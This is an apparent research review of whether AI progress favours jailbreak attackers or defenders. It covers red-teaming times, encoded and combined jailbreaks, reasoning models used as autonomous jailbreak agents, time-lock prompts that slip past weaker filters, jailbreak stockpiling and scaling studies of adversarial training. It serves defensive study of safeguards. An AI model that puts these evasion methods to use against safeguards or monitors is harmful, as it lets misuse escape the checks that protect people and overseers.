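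Expert time has its own problems, and Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". Apart from skill, it reflects whether the attacker has a lucky idea early on. The Institute published one time for each system in each comparison. Suppose that finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same constant chance of success in every minute on both systems. The probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first would then be

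1 / (1 + r).

The chance of luck alone producing a gap at least this large is 1 in 11 for a tenfold gap and 1 in 43 for the 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and seven hours. Real searches are less random than this calculation assumes, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that luck is a poor explanation for the largest gap. For the smaller gaps, luck is a fairly good reason not to read much into their exact size, especially as the Institute chose which pairs to publish. The measure can also understate improvement, because the Institute's attackers have become more skilled over the two years. A later system that takes them seven hours to break might have taken them longer earlier in that period.

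A more serious objection is that capability and investment may work together. A simple way to write this is

robustness = aC + bI + cCI,

where C is capability, I is investment, and a, b and c are constants. An additional unit of investment then adds b + cC. If c is positive, the same safety work achieves more on a more capable model, even if a is close to zero and capability does nothing by itself. A plot of robustness against capability alone could look almost flat in that case, because companies invest such different amounts.

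Safety training may work better on more capable models. The Institute counts deliberative alignment as a safeguard that companies added, but it depends on a model that can reason about written rules, so a much weaker model would gain little from the same training. There is also some evidence that adversarial training improves robustness more in larger models. If so, the Institute would still be right that companies have to do the safety work to get the benefit, but "investment, not capability" would be too sharp a division.

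Greater capability can also weaken safeguards. The Institute describes a system in which a weaker model monitors a more capable one. An attacker may be able to communicate with the main model in a language or code that the monitor can't interpret. Making the main model more capable without improving the monitor would then make the whole system easier to attack.

### Tests in 2026

The Institute said it would publish further editions of its report, but its list of red-teaming posts up to late November 2026 includes no second edition and no repeat of the GPQA comparison. Its work on individual releases provides some later evidence. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute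 could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI put far more work into its next release. The *GPT-5.6* system card describes more than 700,000 GPU hours spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and more than a month of testing by four private teams. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak from the automated search let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, almost exactly its normal score. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further defences, none. General capability can hardly explain the drop from 10.0% to zero, since OpenAI changed the defences in response to this attack. The drop is therefore some of the most direct evidence that safety work matters, although it concerns only one jailbreak.

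The Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Its testers could see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so real attackers would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The times are not comparable with those from 2025 because the subject was different and the testers had inside information. Still, even after a very large investment, a system can remain breakable by well-informed experts within a working day.

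The same system card shows that a newer model's refusals can become slightly weaker when its developer has other priorities. On prompts about severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On harmless biology prompts, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. OpenAI had trained the model both to refuse harmful biology requests and to answer harmless ones. OpenAI says it concentrated on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused far more of the cybersecurity jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests. This fits the investment view, but Astra is also more capable, which could also explain the improvement.

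### Imperfect safeguards and the adaptation buffer

The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards are worth spending on even if experts can break every system, because they can delay malicious use. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities that only a few leading systems have today will later be available in many cheaper ones, and somebody will release some of those without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can lengthen what the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". This period begins when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability, and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. In the meantime, governments can strengthen their rules, and others can use the same capability for protection.

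In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner presents the idea as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to modify what AI systems can do.

Safeguards on closed models may provide only a short buffer. When the Institute published its report, it estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model has a dangerous ability, safeguards on closed models no longer keep that ability from anyone who can run the open model.

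Before then, the length of the delay depends on the attacker. Seven hours of work is no real obstacle to a skilled and determined group. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, so the safeguards may hold back the much larger number of people who lack that skill. But a novice can use an attack that someone else has published, as the 10-minute result shows. The safeguards will keep delaying novices only if the company finds and fixes published jailbreaks quickly, and it has to keep paying for that work as long as the system is in use.

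## The view that attackers gain at least as much from progress

Developers could keep improving safeguards and still fall behind attackers, because attackers benefit from the same progress in AI. People who hold this view can accept that any given attack fails more often against newer models. But they worry that newer models also give attackers new ways to attack and better tools, and are more useful to an attacker who gets past their safeguards.

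### Two weaknesses in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these aims against each other, for example by surrounding a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions that a refusal would break. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model will not solve this, because the conflict is in what training rewards. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. In simplified form, its training maximises

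R − βD + γL,

where R is a score for good answers, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The constants β and γ set how much D and L count.

D can keep training from teaching a model to refuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model initially refuses a plainly worded request 10% of the time. Raising that to 90% adds about 1.8 to D. If an attacker's framing makes refusal so unnatural that the model initially refuses only 0.01% of the time, reaching the same 90% adds about 8.0. A reward large enough to teach refusal of the plain request may therefore be too small to teach it under the attacker's framing.

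Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining uses a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues found a clear case where a model's new ability created a weakness. They put 32 harmful requests into a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful help on 3% of them, and its replies to 91% were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The more capable GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful help on 34%. But GPT-4 was harder to fool in other ways. The best role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

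Neither model was safer than the other against an attacker who could use whichever of 28 attacks worked on each request. All 32 requests succeeded against both models and against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude had resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but this did not change the result.

Attackers can also combine techniques. A set of n techniques has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so each new technique roughly doubles the number, and no developer can train a model on every combination. How much this matters depends on whether the model has learned to recognise a harmful purpose or only familiar wording.

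### What has changed since 2023

Some of the gaps that Wei and colleagues described have narrowed. In the cipher example from OpenAI's o1, the model's ability to read a disguised request helped the defender. Developers have also found ways to reduce the conflict between objectives. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave describes how OpenAI trains models to answer only the safe part of a question, which provides an option between complete help and a flat refusal. For example, a request about making explosives might get safety advice and a list of licensed professionals.

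*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalisation and reports that techniques a model resists separately can succeed when combined. FAR.AI applied the same principle in testing about 1,500 combinations. Gleave says most of the techniques would fail alone, yet hundreds of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two results count against the idea that a growing number of combinations must overwhelm any defence, although FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks.

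New abilities keep adding situations that safety training must cover. For instance, models now accept very long inputs, but much of their safety training still uses short conversations. An attacker can use a long conversation to create conditions very different from those in which the model learned to refuse. Gleave expects the work of covering such conditions to grow exponentially with the length of the input.

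### Capable models as attackers

A person who wants to jailbreak a model can now ask another model to do it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions to jailbreak a target and left them to plan and hold each ten-turn conversation on their own. The researchers used 70 harmful requests and nine targets, and counted an attack as successful only when an answer got the highest score for harmful detail.

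At least one pairing of attacker and target succeeded for 68 of the 70 requests (97%). When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, without an attacking model, even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them. Using the attacking models required little expertise.

The 97% figure takes the best result from 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it doesn't describe the risk to any one product. The four attackers together succeeded on 2.86% of the requests against Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% against DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on 13%, partly because Qwen3 kept revealing its strategy to the target. It also sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

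Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models can undo the safeguards of earlier ones. This is a forecast, because their experiment did not compare successive generations of attackers. Panfilov and colleagues provide better evidence for it: they found that more capable models are better attackers. A product that hasn't changed can therefore become easier to break when someone releases a better open-weight model.

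This also weakens the capability view's most hopeful forecast. If success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, an attacker whose model improves as quickly as the target keeps the same chance of success. Automation also helps attackers find new attacks. AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the UK AI Security Institute built an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's classifiers, which had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming.

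### What a weaker classifier can miss

Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker monitor may miss a request written in a code that only the main model can read.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalize a version of this argument using time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of step-by-step computation to open. If a prompt hides an instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can recover the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot. Assuming that these puzzles exist, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an attacker and a model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent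 ones.

Ball and colleagues prove their theorem by constructing a model whose behaviour, they accept, may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but leaves open how well a filter protects any actual one. It still seems relevant in practice, because Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, exploited the same difference in computing power to get past the safeguards of four commercial chat services.

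A developer could use a slower and more capable filter, but the filter would eventually need as much computing power as the main model. Ball and colleagues add that the developer might then use the filter as the main model, but would still have to make sure it was safe.

There are less expensive ways around this difficulty. The theorem covers filters that examine the prompt from outside, so it doesn't apply to the model's own refusals or to a detector that reads the main model's internal signals as the model interprets the prompt. A classifier can also check the answer, which usually has to be readable to help the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove a limit on checking answers too, but their proof assumes a model whose harmful answers are indistinguishable from safe ones. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a small prompt filter alone, and the leading developers already use other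 layers.

### Whether one open route is enough

Attackers have a further advantage if they need only one route to a harmful answer, because the developer must then block every route. Suppose there are 200 routes and the developer has a 99% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance of blocking all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Adding layers of defence can improve the defender's odds. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through all three. Each route then has a 99.9% chance of being blocked, and the chance that all 200 are blocked is about 82%. Real layers are less independent than this. Gleave warns that a detector using the main model's internal signals may fail on the same prompts as the model, so adding it may help less than one would expect from testing it separately.

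Defenders can even gain the advantage when an attacker needs help with a long project. The model then has to understand the harmful aim and keep cooperating through a lot of text without any monitor noticing. The attacker has to succeed at every step, while a single detection may be enough to stop them. This is the main reason Gleave, after a decade of scepticism about solving adversarial robustness, now thinks defenders who use the right technologies have the advantage when attackers seek detailed harmful help over many turns. He still expects that a determined expert could find a universal jailbreak for any current model. Someone who lacks only one piece of information also has a much easier task than someone who needs help throughout.

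### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Researchers and companies may not be seeing the best attacks that exist. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on the blog dlscience, argues that an attacker may get more from a good jailbreak by keeping it secret until a more capable model arrives. Using it now would give the developer a chance to notice and patch it.

The essay sets this out as a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which model capability doubles. The attacker gains one unit of value from using the jailbreak today and one more unit for each doubling of capability. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

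U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ,

or no delay if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which raises the expected value to 1.9 units. With a half-life under about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

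The result therefore depends on h, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software vulnerabilities survive for a median of about five years. Using that figure for h gives a best delay of nearly seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Five years is probably far too long for a jailbreak, because it also has to keep working on models trained after its discovery.

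The risk that someone else publishes first can shorten the half-life considerably. If ordinary improvements to safeguards would give a half-life of 12 months, and independent discovery by others would give one of four months, the rates add:

1/h = 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3.

The combined half-life is three months, which leaves almost no reason to wait. Many people search for jailbreaks using similar published techniques, so an attack built from familiar parts is a poor choice to save for later, and an unusual one known only to a well-funded group is a better choice.

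Bounties have a similar effect. A holder who cares only about money should accept a payment that exceeds the expected value of waiting. In the 12-month example, the payment would have to be nearly twice what the attack is worth today. A spy agency may refuse any price, but bounties also increase the number of honest searchers, who may find and report the agency's method. Attracting these searchers probably matters more than buying secrets from people who already have them.

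General improvements to a classifier can stop an attack that its developer has never seen, which gives the attacker a reason to use it early. But if the developer patches attacks soon after their first use, the attacker may get only one chance and has more reason to save the attack for a valuable target. The essay's model assumes that an attack can be used roughly once. An attacker who could use the same jailbreak quietly for months would gain little by waiting.

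The essay also assumes that attackers plan strategically. It considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Other groups have immediate uses for jailbreaks. Gleave cites University of Cambridge research which found that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram use language models to work on explosives and train one another to jailbreak the models, so they are sharing methods that work now.

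If attackers do withhold jailbreaks, safety estimates based on observed misuse will be too optimistic. Commissioned red-teaming is less prone to this bias because the testers are paid to report their best attacks. However, the essay also notes that red-teaming can miss people who could produce strong jailbreaks but may not be trying yet, because current models are too weak to be useful to them. Gleave likewise expects attackers to work harder as the possible gains increase. A system that takes weeks to break today may therefore face much more determined attackers later, even if its safeguards never get worse.

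### Failure rate and expected harm

A falling attack success rate can accompany rising harm. To a first approximation,

expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success.

In an invented example, people make 10,000 attempts a year to misuse a model. With an older model, 8% succeed and each success causes one unit of harm, for a total of 800 units. With a newer model, only 2% succeed, but each success causes ten units of harm because the model can do more. The total is then 10,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 2,000 units. Expected harm is 2.5 times as high, even though the safeguards are four times as good by the usual measure, the attack success rate.

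The attack success rate on the newer model would have to fall to 0.8% to keep expected harm at its old level. If the model's abilities also attracted twice as many attempts, the rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

The harm from a successful jailbreak depends partly on how well the jailbroken model works. Gleave describes an experiment at ETH Zurich in which researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them. The accuracy of the models' answers fell by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no such loss in some newer models. If that holds generally, attackers now get nearly the full benefit of a model's greater ability, and developers have lost an accidental protection.

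In the formula, harm per success should count only harm the attacker could not have caused another way, such as with a search engine or an open-weight model, and this is very hard to estimate. Multiplying averages can also mislead. If better safeguards stop thousands of novices but none of the few experts who cause most of the damage, the success rate falls sharply but expected harm hardly changes. The formula shows only that judging whether progress favours attackers requires evidence about the number of attempts and their consequences, as well as the success rate.

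### What defenders gain

Defenders can also use more capable models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. During training, it earned rewards for causing failures in a varied group of defending models, which earned rewards for resisting and completing their original tasks. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that differed from its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

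OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. This is a large improvement, but these attacks were prompt injections, which test a different skill from refusing harmful requests. The model was also tested against the same attacker used in its training. OpenAI reports that further training of this kind uncovered new threats that could break existing models.

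Still, the method gives the defender some advantages. OpenAI can keep its best attacking model private, attack a new product before release and retrain it on the failures. An outsider with an equally good attacking model has to work through the public service, where the company may notice the attacks. But extra computing power may help attackers more than it helps developers who use adversarial training, according to earlier work that Panfilov and colleagues cite.

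Models can also help design the defences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise the most successful programs, to search for better detectors of misuse in Google's Gemini. They used the same system to find stronger attacks for testing those detectors.

A company that hosts its model can also respond after an attack. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but Gleave says developers can retrain a separate classifier cheaply. After one reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). During one collaboration, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which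 OpenAI used to fix products and improve its monitoring. These measures don't protect open-weight models, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak.

Reasoning models have also made monitoring somewhat easier. Gleave finds that even after a successful jailbreak, it is hard to stop a model from mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it. The company can then close the account, but this is a weak penalty for now because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account, which would make repeated bans costly without forcing ordinary users to prove their identity.

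## Does model size alone make refusals more robust?

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack, but they do seem to learn better from safety training. If general understanding were enough to make refusals robust, larger models should resist attacks better even without being trained to. If robustness depends on safety work, size alone should make little difference. If progress helps attackers more than defenders, some larger models should be easier to break than smaller ones.

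### Comparing models within one family

Commercial products are poorly suited to testing the effect of size because they also differ in training data, refusal training and classifiers. Comparing models within one family, which a single developer trains at several sizes in a similar way, removes most of these differences.

Some model families are better suited than others to testing the effect of size alone. Pythia is a family of research models in which every size was trained on the same public text in the same order. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are far more capable, but Alibaba has not released their training data, and the sizes differ in more than parameter count. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends testing at least five sizes, with the largest 100 times the size of the smallest. Researchers should also start from models without refusal training and give them all the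 same safety training. Most earlier studies used two to five sizes or mixed several families.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive experiment of this kind for *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly used classification tasks, in which the model chooses between two labels. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so no judge has to decide what counts as harmful. The six tasks were to

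- detect spam emails,
- tell positive film reviews from negative ones,
- pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations,
- pick the more harmless of two conversations,
- check whether two passwords match, and
- say which of two words is longer.

They also put harmful requests from StrongREJECT to Qwen2.5 chat models and measured refusals directly.

The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Howe and colleagues trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary examples of its task, then used three attacks that add a short string of text to the input. The first tries random strings. The second is much stronger and uses gradients, which are computed inside the target model and show which changes to the string would shift its answer. The third builds the string step by step using a small language model. The researchers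 counted only inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack, because a weak model's ordinary mistakes would otherwise count as successful attacks.

### Size without safety training

The gradient attack changed nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers on film reviews, but less than 20% of the largest model's. On spam, however, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to attack, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and the result on helpfulness was unclear.

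In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about an earlier stage of the project, Gleave (2024) called the overall pattern "a mess". He pointed out that even the good results were inefficient. On spam, reducing attack success from about 90% to 10% took a roughly thousandfold increase in model size.

Robustness rose more consistently with size in the tests on harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 chat model was more robust than the one below it. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which these models had received and the classifiers had not. That is plausible, although nobody outside Alibaba can check whether every size received the same training. The models also differed before any attack, with the smallest refusing about 56% of the plain requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refusing 98%.

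### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues next tested the effect of safety training. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. A short course of training thus improved robustness about as much as a thousandfold increase in size had on the tasks where size helped most.

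Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned from fewer attack examples. But each round takes more computing power, or compute, on a larger model, because every training step involves all of its parameters. Total compute was therefore higher for larger models.

Canale reanalysed the public data from this experiment, after registering the method in advance. Across eight Pythia sizes, the adversarial-training compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew approximately as

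N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for this training. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large costs ten times as much, because every size reads the same amount of text. Robustness costs more in total for the larger model, but as a share of the pretraining budget it falls by about 60%. That is encouraging for developers, though the training schedule varied with model size and Canale's figure covers only the type of attack used in training.

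Training against one attack is of limited use if it doesn't help against others. Classifiers of every size that had trained on the gradient attack also resisted the weaker step-by-step attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the string from the very end of the input to near the end, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones often did not. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Larger models therefore generalised further from their training, but not very far. One exception was training on random strings, which helped smaller models against the gradient attack but did little for larger ones.

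### How attack success grows with compute

Attackers got much steadier returns from compute than defenders got from size. Howe and colleagues found that the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute spent on the attack. If p is the success rate and C is the attack compute, this log-logit relation is

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀ C + b,

or, without the logarithms,

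p / (1 − p) = 10ᵇ × Cᵃ.

The constant b sets how vulnerable the model is at the start, and a sets how quickly p rises with compute. When success is rare, p grows approximately as Cᵃ. When success is nearly certain, the failure rate shrinks approximately as C⁻ᵃ.

Suppose a = 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by ten and raises the success rate to about 9%. A hundred times the compute raises it to 50%, and a thousand times to 91%. If a is only 0.5, the same thousandfold increase raises the success rate from 1% to 24%. A model that looks safe against an attack run with little compute may therefore be quite unsafe against the same attack run for longer, and testing at only one compute level cannot show how quickly the success rate rises.

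Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, including larger Pythia models under the step-by-step attack on spam. Larger models always took more total compute to attack, because each attack step takes more compute on a larger model. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

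### The offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then combined the two sides in a chart for Pythia on the spam task. The horizontal axis shows how much compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows how much an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and there is one line for each model size. If D is the defender's compute and A is the attacker's, a straight line on this chart means

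A = k × Dˢ,

where s is the slope and k sets the height of the line.

A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must double theirs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Every line in the chart has a slope below 1. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much compute when the defender doubles theirs, so if both sides double, the attacker succeeds more than 2% of the time. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

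The slope describes how the compute each side needs grows, but not which side needs more at the start. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining compute on each input initially succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute cut this to under 10%. That is ten times the compute of one attack, but the developer trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for each input. The attack may still be worthwhile for someone who needs only one success.

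Howe and colleagues think defence might win in the long run because the lines for larger models lie higher on the chart and further to the left. A developer can move to a higher line by using a larger model, as well as along the current line by doing more adversarial training. Suppose again that the slope is 0.5. If the developer does 100 times as much adversarial training, the attacker needs ten times as much compute. If the developer also switches to a larger model whose line is 20 times higher, the attacker needs 200 times as much, which is more than the defender's hundredfold increase in training. This leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, but developers usually do that pretraining for other reasons.

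The argument holds only if the lines keep rising well beyond the sizes in the experiment, and the researchers present it as a possibility, not a forecast. Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, had been more pessimistic in his earlier talk. He said the balance strongly favoured attackers and hardly changed with size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. Better defences could also change the slope, since the experiment used a simple and fairly compute-intensive form of adversarial training, with no separate filters.

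### Tests on chat models

Studies of ordinary chat models come closer to the question about refusals, but they are less controlled. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions in 12 ways, including directly. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, where a positive value means that larger models tended to be easier to break. This was far from statistically significant (p = 0.51 after correction for multiple tests). If the 59 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.15 to +0.36, which makes a strong benefit from size unlikely among models of these sizes.

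The average combines opposite effects. For two attacks that rely on long, elaborate prompts, the correlations were significant, at +0.44 and +0.50. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models resist these attacks because they can't follow them. One of the two attacks never succeeded against Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, but succeeded 93% of the time against the version with 1 billion. Resistance that comes from failing to understand an attack, rather than from a safeguard, disappears as models improve. On plain requests, by contrast, models with better general knowledge gave harmful help much less often.

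Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families were much more robust than smaller ones. Pal put 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared GPT and DeepSeek models and found nearly the opposite. Among DeepSeek models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, most attacks worked better on the largest than on the smallest.

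| Study | Family | Parameters (billions) | Attack success, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 7, 72 | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% |
| Pal | Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 1, 3, 70 | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 29.1%, 39.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 14 | 45.2%, 50.4%, 40.5%, 40.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, gradient attack | Distilled DeepSeek | 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 | 33.4%, 43.1%, 44.7%, 35.9%, 55.3% |

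The two smaller Llama models rank in opposite orders in Pal's study and Wang and colleagues' study. This may be partly because of how the judges treated confused replies. Pal found that small models often gave replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear help. If none of these replies count as successful attacks, the Qwen2.5 figures become 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%. This correction is deliberately harsh, but it removes almost all of the difference between the two smaller Qwen2.5 models.

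The drop between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters remains after the correction. However, Pal ran the smaller models on a local machine in a compressed form and used a commercial service for the larger ones, which may have had different settings or its own filters. The large improvement appears exactly where both the model size and the setup change. Pal acknowledges this and notes that running one model both ways would have been the decisive check.

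Pal's data also count somewhat against the idea that larger models are better at recognizing disguised requests. Putting a request inside a jailbreak prompt multiplied its odds of success by between 5.7 and 18 for every model, and there was only weak evidence that this increase differed between small and large models. The larger models did better mainly because fewer plain requests succeeded against them. Those success rates were so low, often around 2%, that a few mistakes by the judge could change this result.

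The rising trend that Wu and colleagues found is no better supported. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 reasoning model, so they are not strictly one family. They also gave harmful help on 34% to 42% of plain requests, which suggests that they had few safeguards that size could strengthen or weaken. The GPT half of the comparison can't be used to test the effect of size, because OpenAI does not publish those models' parameter counts.

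Training can make a large difference even when size stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested three distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek's own version had an average attack success rate of 28.9%, while two that other researchers had trained on examples of safety reasoning had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%, although some of that gain may be over-refusal. Two broader comparisons differ on whether safety improves with size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that safety improved with size in Gemma but worsened in Llama, Qwen and two other families. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, but that the training after pretraining matters most.

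The type of attack may explain some of this disagreement. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute an attacker needs, finds that larger size strongly deters gradient attacks, which require a lot of compute, but gives very little protection against ready-made prompts, which require little. An attacker can also avoid much of the extra compute by developing an attack on a small model and then using it on a large one.

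### Why seven models cannot settle a trend

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models from five developers, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be more robust, but the p-value was 0.12. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their data don't show whether it does.

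With seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rough 95% interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so it includes both a very strong benefit from size and a slight disadvantage. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of −0.5, which would be an important effect, only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 29 models. Using 250 prompts per model makes each model's score more precise but does not increase the number of models compared.

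The result depends just as much on what counts as a harmful answer. Niloy and Rahaman counted answers that their automated judge labelled either harmful or partly harmful. If only the first label counts, the correlation changes from −0.64 to about +0.32. The judge was Microsoft's Phi-4, which was also the largest model tested, so it graded its own answers. With so few models, one outlier such as Mistral-7B can also have a large effect. It gave at least partly harmful answers to 62% of the prompts, twice the rate of any other model.

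### From small models to frontier systems

Size alone does not reliably make refusals more robust. Howe and colleagues found clear exceptions in well-controlled experiments, and the studies of chat models disagree about whether larger models are more or less robust. In the capability-gap study by Panfilov and colleagues, the larger Qwen model was more robust than the smaller one, but the larger Llama model was less robust. The evidence better fits a benefit from size that depends on safety training. Larger models learn resistance from fewer examples and generalize it somewhat better. According to Canale's summary, Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that models trained on human preferences became harder to red-team as they grew, while models without that training did not.

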